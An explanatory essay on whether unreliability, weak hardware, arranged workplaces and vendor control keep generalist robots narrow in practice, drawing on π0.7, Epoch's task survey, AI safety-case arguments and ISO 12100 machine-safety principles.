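# Whether practical deployment limits keep generalist robots effectively narrow

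## What generalist robots are and what it means to call them narrow

A generalist robot is controlled by a model trained on many tasks, and often on many robot bodies, whereas an older robot follows a program that an engineer wrote for one job. The model turns an instruction in ordinary words, such as "clean up the kitchen", and the view from the robot's cameras into arm movements. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal for the industry*, an article of October 2026, lists what start-ups have done with models from one US company, Physical Intelligence: scooped dirt on a construction site, harvested strawberries, portioned ingredients in commercial kitchens, folded laundry and helped to feed cows. One family of models covers all these tasks, but each machine does very few of them. The loader on the construction site, for example, doesn't fold laundry.

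One reading of this gap is that frequent failures, weak hardware, restricted workplaces and the control vendors keep after delivery hold the robots to narrow work, whatever their models might do in principle. The other is that few of these limits were meant to hold robots back, so they can disappear, one at a time or together, as the technology and the business improve. Choosing between these readings requires some knowledge of how the robots work and a definition of "narrow" that fits a machine with broad software.

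### From a fixed program to a trained model

A factory arm that welds car bodies is an example of the older kind of robot. An engineer stores a sequence of positions in the arm's controller, a conveyor and clamps bring each car body to the same spot, and the arm repeats the sequence for each one. Some arms have sensors that correct for small offsets, but the job stays fixed. If the clamps held a chair instead of a car body, the arm would make much the same movements.

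According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, most humanoid robots that jump and dance replay motions planned in advance, and the behaviour collapses if an object shifts. Figure builds a different kind of humanoid, so it has a reason to put this strongly. But Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, makes a similar complaint. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra calls traditional automation techniques "often too rigid to be practical" for a job where the items, the soft packaging and the workflow keep changing.

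A narrow robot and a generalist one can use the same hardware. The UR5e is a heavy industrial arm that is hard to steer by hand and can repeat a programmed motion for years. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model controlling a pair of them to fold T-shirts, although the company had collected no folding data on those arms. So the welding arm is narrow because of its program, and if a UR5e controlled by a general model also ends up doing one job, there must be another reason.

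### How the model turns an instruction into movement

Generalist robots usually run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. One example is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. The paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in enough detail to follow it through a full cycle.

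Physical Intelligence's π0.7 takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt as input. The images come from up to four cameras: one facing forward, one on each wrist and, on mobile robots, one at the rear. The model can take up to six frames from each camera, a second apart, which gives it a short memory. A prompt for kitchen work might name the task (peel vegetables) and the current step (pick up the peeler), then add a target time for the whole job, a quality score of 5 out of 5 and a label indicating no mistakes. The score and label are useful because Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on slow, clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones, all labelled accordingly, so asking for top quality steers the model towards the movements it learned from the good ones.

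All this is processed by the backbone, a vision-language network with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The backbone started out as Gemma3, a Google model already trained on images and text. Because of that training, a robot can respond to the word "peeler" without an engineer having written a peeler detector. The backbone passes on arrays of numbers that represent the scene and the instruction together.

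A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, reads these numbers and produces the movement. It uses a technique called flow matching, which starts with random values and refines them in five passes into a short sequence of commands for the joints or gripper. Each sequence, called an action chunk, has 50 steps. Flow matching suits robots because there are often several good ways to grasp an object, and averaging two of them can produce a bad grasp.

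The robot then carries out only the first 15 or 25 of those steps before it switches to a new chunk based on newer images. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots run at 50 steps a second, so the model plans one second ahead. A simple controller pushes each joint towards its target. Computing a chunk on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, takes 38 milliseconds in the leanest version and up to 127 with memory and extra images. The arm keeps moving during the computation because the developers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training, so that each new chunk would join smoothly onto the current movement.

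This cycle uses no stored path. If someone moves the peeler, the next images show its new position and the next chunk of actions can move the arm there. But without a stored path, nobody can work out in advance everything the arm might do, whereas an engineer can do this for a welding robot by reading its program.

Two slower processes can run alongside. A high-level policy, a second network of the same design, can write the next step in words ("open the fridge door"). A 14-billion-parameter image generator can draw what the cameras should show once the step is complete, drawing a new picture whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. The picture shows details that the words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle.

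Figure divides the work differently, splitting its Helix 02 into three layers. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and a small network trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. A humanoid needs that last layer because it has to balance on two legs, unlike arms bolted to a table. In both designs, though, a single trained system accepts new instructions without new code.

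### How the model learns, and how people help it

Training comes in two stages. In pretraining, the developer fits the model to a large mixed collection of data. For π0.7 this included demonstrations on many robots, recordings of earlier models at work, videos of people doing tasks, and images and text from the web. Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly from a distance or from beside it and the system records images and movements together. Ai and colleagues write the objective as

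$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\,C_t)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, D is the data, o is the recent images and joint positions, C is the prompt, and a is the movements that came next in the recording. Training adjusts θ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible given the images, joint positions and prompt. The action expert works with an approximation of this quantity. Nothing in the formula restricts the robot to one job or one room, so any such restriction has to come from the data or from outside the model.

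The second stage, fine-tuning, is further training on data from one task, robot or site. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced a service for outside companies, describes the routine. A company collects demonstrations, trains a model on them, tests it on the robot, and uses the failures to choose what to collect next. Understanding Robots explains why general robot models often need fine-tuning when general language models do not. Physical tasks and robot bodies vary enormously, the work requires greater accuracy, and for many jobs the start-up trying to automate them may have the only data. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 matches fine-tuned models on several jobs without fine-tuning, but its service for customers is built around fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one copy for strawberries leaves the original model as broad as it was, and another company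 can adapt another copy to something else.

People still help robots after they start work. An intervention is an occasion when a person, on site or remote, has to help the robot finish a task, often by briefly teleoperating it. New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* describes how a specialist looks through the cameras of Isaac 0, a home robot from the San Francisco start-up Weave Robotics, takes over its arms for 5 to 10 seconds, straightens the fold and hands control back. Ultra also uses such corrections to train the next version of its model.

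Coaching is a lighter kind of help, in which a person gives verbal instructions one step at a time and the model still produces every movement. When Physical Intelligence asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed part of the task after some false starts. It did much better when a person coached it with commands such as "open the air fryer". The developers then used records of the coaching to train a high-level policy that issued the steps without a person. It is debatable how new the task was, since The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points to a closely similar clip in the training data.

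These kinds of help affect what a video or a sales claim shows about a robot. If a person is teleoperating the robot, its performance shows what the body can do but is not evidence of what the model can do. Coaching does test the model, but only on carrying out the steps, because a person does the planning.

### What "narrow" means for such a robot

Effective narrowness is the state of a robot whose model could attempt many tasks but which in practice does few, in few places. What the robot does in practice lies in the overlap of four sets of tasks:

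- those that the model can attempt, meaning that it responds to the instruction with movements that go some way towards the goal;
- those that it completes reliably enough for someone to leave it to the work;
- those that the body has the reach, strength, hands and mobility to do;
- those that the setting and the vendor permit.

The meaning of "enough" in the second set depends on how bad a failure would be. A creased shirt takes a few seconds to refold, but a dropped pan of hot oil does far more harm, so a success rate that is acceptable for folding shirts is too low for carrying hot oil. Human help also changes the threshold. New Atlas reports that Isaac 0 folds T-shirts on its own but needs a person's help with pillowcases, so pillowcases are among its working tasks only as long as Weave pays people to watch.

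Isaac 0 is also a clear example of a robot limited by its body. According to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026), it has two six-axis arms, single-axis hands and a stationary base. Because the base is stationary, no improvement in the model will enable it to carry a basket upstairs. Weave's answer is a different robot, Isaac 1, which according to New Atlas "promises to do a lot more".

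Even when a robot's model and body are capable of a task, its owner may lack permission to use it for that task. Understanding Robots reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee bought the cheap version of a robot dog from the Chinese maker Unitree and could use it only with the supplied controller; he could not program it to do anything else. Unitree sells programmable versions of its legged robots at three to four times the price.

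The sets are not independent, since a clumsy gripper lowers reliability and a tidy workplace raises it. Their overlap also matters to the dispute between the two readings, because several conditions can exclude the same task. If three of the four conditions exclude a task, the robot looks as confined as before when one of them is removed, but if only one excludes it, the robot can take up the task as soon as that condition is gone. A long period of narrow behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how many obstacles remain.

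### A robot that only folds laundry

Weave also has robots folding customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. They run on a version of π0.6, the general-purpose predecessor of π0.7, that was fine-tuned for folding, and remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. Ultra's warehouse robots also use π0.6 as their base model, but they pack parcels, and neither company's robots do the other's work.

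Parcel packing can serve as the test. The model meets the first condition in its general form, since Ultra's copy packs parcels every day. The laundromat's copy had its extra training on clothes, however, and without fine-tuning on parcels it would probably pack too unreliably to be left unsupervised. The robot's body might be adequate. Weave describes the robots it places in businesses as earlier commercial versions of its home robots, and two arms with simple grippers at a table are a reasonable start for putting goods in bags. Even a capable robot would not pack parcels there, because a laundromat has no orders to pack and Weave put the robots there to fold.

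If the laundromat robots stand on a fixed base, as Isaac 0 does, they can't deliver finished laundry to a customer's door, and neither new training nor a new contract would change that. So when a robot only folds laundry, the reasons it doesn't do other tasks vary by task. A few weeks of data collection would make some of those tasks possible, but others would require a new machine.

### Limits that someone designed and limits that nobody did

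Confinement by design is a limit deliberately built in to restrict what a robot can do, such as the fence around a welding cell, a cap on the force an arm may exert, or the robot's fixed program. A contingent limit also restricts the robot, but nobody put it there for that purpose. Examples include high failure rates, high prices, and the trouble Weave's robot has with pillowcases.

A deliberate limit differs from a contingent one in having a purpose, which need not be safety. Unitree's robot dog is locked by design, but the price of the unlocked version suggests a commercial motive. Cloud-hosted inference, in which the model runs on remote computers and the robot depends on a connection, is harder to classify. Understanding Robots gives one reason developers favour it, which is that a copy of the model on a customer's machine would be easy to steal. The dependence on a network is then a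 side effect, and Physical Intelligence acknowledges that some of its early users had trouble with connectivity. The limit is contingent if a robot cannot work in a barn because the signal is poor, but deliberate if the vendor cuts off the robot's access because it dislikes what the owner is doing.

The distinction affects how a limit ends. Someone has to decide to take down a fence, but a failure rate can fall with the next version of the model without anyone deciding that the robot should do more. The two readings disagree mainly about whether anyone can rely on contingent limits.

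A robot kept narrow by either kind of limit is not necessarily safe. Narrowness describes how many tasks a robot does and in how many places, not how much harm it can cause there. The welding arm does one thing and can kill a person who walks into its path, which is why it has a fence. More recently, Physical Intelligence has shown one of its models controlling a wheel loader from the company Actor in Utah, filling a dump truck with no operator inside the loader. That loader is about as narrow as the laundry robot and far more dangerous. Timing can matter as much as weight. Understanding Robots warns that even a half-second delay in a robot's response could lead to a serious safety incident, and this applies whether the robot has one task or fifty. Conversely, a light, slow arm that did fifty household chores tolerably well would be broad and might never hurt anyone badly, though its cameras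 would still give a remote operator a view of the home.

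## The case that practical limits keep robots confined

Most people who expect generalist robots to stay narrow for years are disputing optimistic forecasts, such as a robot butler within a few years, rather than proposing a theory of safety. Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data, and Ken Goldberg (2025) argues in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* that they also have far too little data. Based on conversations with many experts, the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) estimated that the remaining work would take many years, maybe even decades. Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992, and Goldberg is a roboticist at UC Berkeley. Both also have a commercial interest, since Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots and Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting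 machines.

Their points, with those of several industry analysts, add up to an argument with five premises:

1. Most useful physical work is manipulation, meaning the handling of objects.
2. Manipulation skills transfer poorly to new objects, places and tasks.
3. Buyers pay only for dependable work.
4. To get dependable work from a robot whose skills transfer poorly, someone has to arrange the setting around it.
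5. If the robot goes wrong even so, its vendor can stop it.

If all five premises hold, a robot with a very general model still ends up doing a few jobs in a few prepared places, where somebody can stop it. None of these writers sets out the argument in exactly this form. The last premise comes from how companies run their fleets, not from the sceptics' reasoning.

### Handling objects

A dancing robot mainly has to control its own body. Brian Machado, who runs the start-up Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything". But a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each react differently when a gripper closes on them, and jobs such as packing boxes or hammering nails consist largely of dealing with those reactions. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, thinks manipulating objects accounts for more than 90 per cent of the value that robots could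 create. That is an executive's guess, and it leaves little room for transport, useful work that robots already do fairly well.

Brooks traces the difficulty to touch. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds; when her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles and needs four times as long. Tesla and Figure have announced plans to train their humanoids on video of people at work, which does not record touch. Engineers had good ways to record sound and pictures long before anyone trained models to transcribe speech and label images, but nobody has an equivalent for touch.

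Touch may matter less than Brooks thinks for any single task, judging by one set of results. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 everyday tasks that he thought would force developers beyond cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence demonstrated 10 of them within four months, without any force sensing, and Holson admitted in a Scientific American interview, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" the approach. But the company collected separate demonstrations for each task, and nearly half the attempts failed. One task was turning a key, and Rivière and Denain (2026) suspect in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, that the robot had trained on those particular locks. So Brooks's other complaint still stands, that a robot hand trained for one task does poorly outside it.

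Understanding AI describes a working robot that transfers its skills poorly. In a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, a robot made by the company Galbot takes boxes off a shelf and drops them into a chute for delivery workers. Although this is the robot's only job, Galbot had to retrain it for every new item the warehouse stocked. That much training makes sense for a job repeated in huge volume, but conventional automation already handles most of those jobs. The remaining jobs tend to be too varied to train for one at a time.

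### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Language models learned from text and images that already existed. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data for a large vision-language model. A robot needs video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and in August 2025 the largest such collection he knew of held about one year of data. Teleoperation adds to the total slowly because eight hours of work produce eight hours of data, as he points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

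Simulation is good enough to teach a robot to walk or do a backflip, but grasping depends on friction and small deformations that simulators get slightly wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including plenty of cooking and folding, but researchers can't yet recover exact finger movements in three dimensions from flat images.

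The 100,000-year figure is a comparison, not a measured requirement. Nobody knows how much data a general robot needs, and a model such as π0.7, which has a pretrained backbone, doesn't have to learn everything from robot data.

The sceptics also disagree about whether more data would help. Goldberg thinks it eventually will, while Brooks thinks video alone can't be enough. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, calls the idea that more data is the answer fundamentally flawed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. This disagreement affects how long the limit might last, because a data shortage ends once enough robots are recording, while supplying a missing sense requires new hardware and probably new research.

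### Arranging the work around the robot

An employer wants a robot that runs for hours without breaking down and is safe near people. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* that when humanoids face a task they are not well trained for, "the system falls apart rapidly". Videos can hide such failures, because a clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene that somebody set up to avoid whatever the robot can't do (Newman 2026, *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*).

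A buyer can get around the problem by changing the workplace. Amazon's Vulcan arm and Boston Dynamics' Stretch both do commercial work because people have removed the difficult parts of the job. Vulcan handles thousands of kinds of goods, but it works in a zone without people, takes items from storage pods, and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Stretch unloads boxes from a container by itself after an employee moves it into position.

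These arrangements are expensive and tie the robot to one place. McKinsey partner Ani Kelkar estimates that the machine itself accounts for only about $20 of every $100 companies spend on deploying robots (Jacobs, *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*). The rest goes on installation and systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. An owner who moves the robot to a different job elsewhere in the building may have to pay much of that again. Lighter humanoids could in theory avoid some of the expense.

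Nobody can arrange a home in this way. Rivière and Denain point out that households could tolerate a slow robot that sometimes fails, but would want it to do many things and to cope with new pans and moved furniture. The premises therefore imply narrow robots in warehouses and hardly any generalist robots in homes. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reports that no laboratory has yet shown a robot that can get around just about any US home, with its steps and clutter. He says the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. He speaks with some authority because one of his former companies has put 55 million narrow cleaning robots in real homes.

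### Stopping a robot from a distance

Robotaxis are not generalist robots, but they show how a vendor can respond when its machines cause problems. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes a power cut that darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

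Waymo could stop a whole fleet, but only after the cars had blocked the streets, and the delay came from a safety check that relied on people being available. Waymo's remedy was to update every car to cross dark junctions more decisively. A vendor with this kind of access can therefore loosen a restriction as easily as impose one. Waymo runs its own cars, though, and a company that sells robots outright may have less control over them.

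### Epoch's survey of 14 tasks

Rivière and Denain offer the most systematic evidence for the premises about transfer and arranged settings. In February 2026 they assigned each of 14 tasks (five industrial, six household and three in navigation) to one of five stages. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots now in use. They assessed the best-performing robot for each task on reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

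| Stage | Meaning | Number | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | 2 | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | 5 | Connect cables inside a PC case; insert small objects such as keys; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills, with reasonable reliability, in controlled surroundings | 3 | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
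| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope | 2 | Transport a person inside a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven value and adequate safety and quality | 2 | Pick and place items of varying fragility and weight; manoeuvre underwater |

All three navigation tasks have left the laboratory. The 11 industrial and household tasks all involve handling objects, and of these only warehouse picking has left the laboratory. No household task has gone beyond "validated in lab". Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the environment is controlled or forgiving. A warehouse is controlled because its owner can design it around the robot. The sea is not controlled, but it is forgiving for an underwater robot that films a pipe, because the robot touches nothing and small errors of position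 rarely matter. A kitchen is neither controlled nor forgiving. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without trouble, but a gripper that misses a glass by 10 centimetres has failed.

Speed matters less than one might expect because the robots, though typically three to ten times slower than people, can work 20 hours a day or while the householder is out. Rivière and Denain regard transfer as the main bottleneck and advise readers not to assume it unless a demonstration explicitly shows it. But they found signs of it in laundry folding and bedroom tidying, where Physical Intelligence's models worked in homes absent from their training data. These are also the two household tasks closest to deployment, which fits the idea that poor transfer holds the others back.

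The stages depend on how the survey defines each task. Robots were already folding towels for commercial customers, but the survey kept laundry in the laboratory category because none was folding the full range of basic clothing commercially. Weave's remotely assisted laundromat robots suggest that laundry is at least close to the pilot stage. The survey also predates π0.7 and describes the best machine for each job rather than one machine that does them all. The robots in production are mostly purpose-built. The survey is therefore good evidence about where autonomous robots can earn money, but weaker evidence about what a single general model could do.

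### How the limits reinforce one another

The argument that robots will stay confined depends on the practical limits reinforcing each other. General-purpose robots at work would be the most natural source of varied data, but as Goldberg observes, those robots don't exist yet. Arranging a workplace to limit surprises makes a robot more dependable, but it also means the robot records little that would prepare it for another job.

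Cost is also a reason to choose single-task robots. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that a flexible robot costs more than a single-task machine, so it pays only if the owner uses it for several tasks. If it is dependable at only one, the buyer is better off with the simpler machine, which leaves one fewer flexible robot gathering experience.

Making humanoids safer can limit what they can do. Brooks notes that many manufacturers are making humanoids lighter, which makes a fall less dangerous. But the lighter machines can't carry much or steady an elderly person getting out of bed, and elderly care is one of the main reasons companies give for building humanoids.

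General robots' dependence on data from other robots could also speed progress up, if those other robots did varied enough jobs. Goldberg himself proposes starting with a job in which the objects vary but the task doesn't, using conventional engineering and human helpers to make the robot reliable enough to sell, and letting it record data as it works. Ambi collected 22 years of data in four years of sorting packages, and has since moved on to stacking them. At that pace, gathering 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years, but 100,000 robots working round the clock could do it in one year.

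### How long the limits last, and how safe the robots are

The sceptics do not claim that the limits are permanent. Goldberg believes general-purpose robots will one day be common. Brooks expects plenty of "humanoids" within fifteen years, many with wheels for feet and simple grippers for hands, built for different specialised jobs. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues for patience partly from history. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and Waymo is now licensed to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. He argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware longer. That history is a better guide to the spread of new machines than to what an installed robot might learn, since a vendor can copy a better model to every robot already in service.

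Those who make this case do not claim that a confined robot is harmless. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking humanoid. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies its mass by eight, and its legs can strike with at least eight times the energy when it falls. Such a machine is also difficult to stop, because the red button on an industrial robot cuts power to the motors, which could make a balancing humanoid fall on whoever is beside it. Brooks's engineers at Rethink Robotics solved a similar problem for robot arms with a circuit that used the motors as brakes once the power was off. In his January 2026 scorecard, however, he says that a solution for falling humanoids still has to be invented.

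## The case that the confinement rests on limits nobody designed

Almost none of the limits in the sceptics' argument exist for safety. Robots fail often because handling objects is hard, and they stay in prepared workplaces because they would fail even more elsewhere. The sceptics' opponents accept most of this description, but they object that the confinement lasts only until someone fixes the robots' shortcomings, which is what robot companies exist to do.

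### What the developers are trying to remove

Physical Intelligence says it wants to create "a model that will control any robot to do any task". Its releases target much the same limits that sceptics complain about. In April 2025 it announced π0.5, which could clean kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. Later that year it published methods for keeping large models precise despite computing delays and for raising success rates by letting robots learn from experience, along with research on learning from videos of people. In March 2026 it added memory for tasks longer than ten minutes and a technique for improving precise work with a few hours of data.

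Some of this work has already improved customers' robots, though the company may not achieve its full ambition. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to its pretraining mixture, the number of interventions per load of laundry fell by half. Weave saw this as a better product, and nobody had a reason to think of it as loosening a restraint.

The Economist reports, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that software, motors and batteries are improving together and prices are falling, but that making a robot do a task once is much easier than making it do the task hundreds of times a day for years. More than 60 per cent of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Even that narrow use can help end the confinement, because robots sold to collect data provide training data for the next model.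 The Shanghai manufacturer AgiBot expects to gather more data as it sells more robots.

The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* notes that people who fear AI's effects "have taken comfort" from factory robots that repeat one task forever. The opposing view is that this comfort depends on engineering problems that well-funded companies are trying to solve. Haon (2026), in a call for papers for a robot safety workshop, puts the funding behind general robot models at more than $18 billion and claims that almost nobody works on making them safe. Haon is recruiting researchers to the field, so the claim about safety work may be a little overstated.

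### Unable or not allowed

AI safety researchers already distinguish between systems that can't do harm and systems that are prevented from doing it. The distinction appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contrasts an inability argument, that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, with a control argument, that specific measures stop it. Early safety cases will probably rely on inability, but once a system becomes capable of serious harm, its developer needs a different argument.

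*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, describes what an inability argument has to establish. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, devises tasks that a system would have to complete before it could cause harm. The developer fine-tunes the system to see whether it can complete them. If it can't, the developer must also show that it will remain unable to as it learns or as people modify it.

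A generalist robot would have trouble meeting that last condition. A vendor might argue that its kitchen robot can't cut anyone because it can't pick up a knife. But Physical Intelligence lets outside companies fine-tune its models on any task they choose to record, so a customer who trained a robot to slice vegetables might invalidate the vendor's safety argument without knowing it existed.

The two kinds of argument sometimes overlap. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups trained refusals with incapability, even though developers design the refusals. These works also cover AI systems in general, and mostly consider harms much worse than a cut finger.

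Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the safety research group Convergent Robotics, ask what could go wrong if robots are "no longer bottlenecked by lack of dexterity". Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, reject the idea that developers can add safety after building a capable robot, and point out that the opportunities for misuse grow with the robot's skills. If they are right, developers should design restrictions while robots are still clumsy, rather than rely on the clumsiness to restrict them.

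The research organisation RAND comes closest to proposing narrowness as a deliberate safeguard. It recommends that designers favour specialised robots and that governments ban combinations of capabilities that pose excessive risks, while conceding that few, if any, such restrictions would avoid harming economic competitiveness. Today's robots are already specialised in practice without a policy to keep them so, which makes it harder to persuade anyone to accept the economic harm of a lasting restriction.

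### Protective measures in machine safety

Engineers have dealt with dangerous machines for much longer than with AI, and their basic standard, ISO 12100, has something to say about accidental limits. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces it in full. A designer works out how people will use and misuse the machine, identifies the hazards, and then reduces the risks in a fixed order:

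1. Inherently safe design changes the machine itself, for example by limiting the weight and speed of its moving parts.
2. Safeguards, such as fences and sensors that detect people, protect against the hazards that remain.
3. Information for use, such as warnings and instructions, tells people about whatever risk is left.

The order reflects how well each measure lasts. Features built into the machine are likely to remain effective, but experience shows that even well-designed safeguards "can fail or be violated" and that people may not follow instructions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision, still covers all three kinds of measure.

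The standard defines a protective measure as one "intended to achieve risk reduction". A high failure rate isn't intended to do that, so it doesn't qualify, even if it makes every employer keep the robot away from people. A clean accident record that resulted from this separation would also be weak evidence of low risk, since under the standard a machine shouldn't be presumed low-risk because it has had few accidents.

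So far this favours the contingency argument, but the reason for the ranking complicates it. A motor too weak to crush a hand protects the hand whether the designer chose it for safety or because it was cheap. The designer's motive starts to matter when the company redesigns the robot. If the motor was a safety choice, the documented risk assessment gives the engineers a reason not to fit a stronger one. If price was the only reason, they can fit a stronger motor once it becomes affordable, and a careful manufacturer would then have to assess the new hazard from scratch.

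A robot's unreliability is a less dependable protection than a weak motor. It comes from the model, so the vendor can reduce it overnight with a remote software update that leaves the machine looking the same.

A generalist robot also fits poorly into the standard's first step. ISO 12100 describes a machine as parts joined together "for a specific application", and the designer begins from its intended use. A designer can list the hazards of welding a car door, but not those of everything an owner might ask a robot to do. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues more broadly that traditional robot safety often assumes constraints that engineers can fix in advance, such as a boundary an arm must not cross, while robots run by general models meet hazards that depend on the situation.

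### Declaring where a robot may work

Developers of automated driving systems handle a related problem by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed the system to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The system is not supposed to drive outside those conditions, even if it might drive well there.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to robots and other AI agents, and covers permission as well as physical feasibility. A robot may be able to steer through a crowded hospital corridor that hospital policy bars it from at certain hours. If it enters during those hours, the safety guarantees lapse. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes how some safety-critical machines enforce such boundaries. A monitor lets the capable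 but unpredictable controller act only while the safety checks hold, and otherwise hands over to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers understand. Systems built on general AI models typically lack this arrangement.

An effectively narrow robot also has a limited range of tasks, but nobody has written down the limits. Suppose a laundry robot gets a new model that lets it handle a hot iron. If the vendor had declared that the robot may only fold, ironing would remain off limits until the vendor changed the declaration. Without that declaration, the owner could ask the robot to iron.

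The declaration is hard to write for a home. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, contrasts streets, which have maps, traffic laws and predictable layouts, with kitchens, which have no equivalent. A domain defined as "kitchens" would exclude almost nothing dangerous, and one that listed every permitted object would defeat the purpose of buying a generalist. Barez instead proposes limits that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that the arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. These limits restrict how the robot moves without narrowing its range of tasks, so they would still hold if the model improved.

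### Who can remove each limit

For the main limits on current robots, whether someone designed a limit doesn't reliably show how hard it is to remove, so a limit's origin is an imperfect guide to how far anyone can rely on it.

| Limit | Who can remove it | Main cost | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent failures (contingent) | The model's developer, or a customer who fine-tunes it | Data and computing, which the developer already pays for | The owner, who sees better work |
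| Weak or stationary body (mostly contingent) | The manufacturer | A redesign, then a new machine for each buyer | Anyone who sees the new robot |
| High price (contingent) | Manufacturers and parts suppliers | Investment in production | Buyers, who see a bargain |
| Fence or separate work zone (designed) | The owner of the site | Other protection for workers, or legal risk | People on the site |
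| Vendor's software lock (designed) | The vendor, or an owner who breaks it | Little for the vendor | Perhaps nobody on the site |

Whether a limit was designed is a poor guide to how easily or visibly it can be removed. A vendor designs a lock on purpose but could lift it remotely in seconds. A robot's weak body is usually not designed as a restriction, yet replacing it means delivering a new machine.

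A limit's origin matters more for whether anyone considers safety when the limit disappears. A manager who takes down a fence has to ask what will protect the workers instead, but nobody asks that when a robot starts dropping fewer shirts, even if people then begin to trust it with heavier things. The contingency argument is therefore right that accidental limits are a poor substitute for safeguards, but for a narrower reason than its supporters sometimes suggest. Some accidental limits will outlast some deliberate ones, but their disappearance won't prompt anyone to reconsider safety.

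### A toy calculation

How quickly the confinement could end depends on whether the limits disappear separately or together. Suppose four limits (unreliability, a weak body, a restricted workplace and vendor control) each have a 20 per cent chance of disappearing in a given year. The numbers are invented, and only the comparison between them matters.

If the limits are independent, the chance that all four disappear in the same year is

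$$0.2^4 = 0.0016,$$

or 0.16 per cent. If a single cause removes all four whenever it removes any, the chance is 20 per cent, which is 125 times higher.

Machine-safety engineers know this problem from backup systems. ISO 12100 defines common cause failures as failures of different items that result from one event and aren't consequences of each other. Two backup pumps offer little protection if the same flood stops both. For the four limits, let *c* be the yearly chance of an event that removes all of them, and let *r* be the chance that any one limit goes by itself in a year without such an event. Then

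$$P(\text{all four go}) = c + (1-c)\,r^4, \qquad c + (1-c)\,r = 0.2.$$

The second equation keeps each limit's total chance of being lost in a year at 20 per cent. With *c* at just 1 per cent, the chance of losing all four in a year rises to about 1.1 per cent, seven times the independent figure. With *c* at 5 per cent, it reaches about 5.1 per cent. Someone who studied each limit separately would find 20 per cent whatever the value of *c*, and could easily miss the change in the chance of losing all four.

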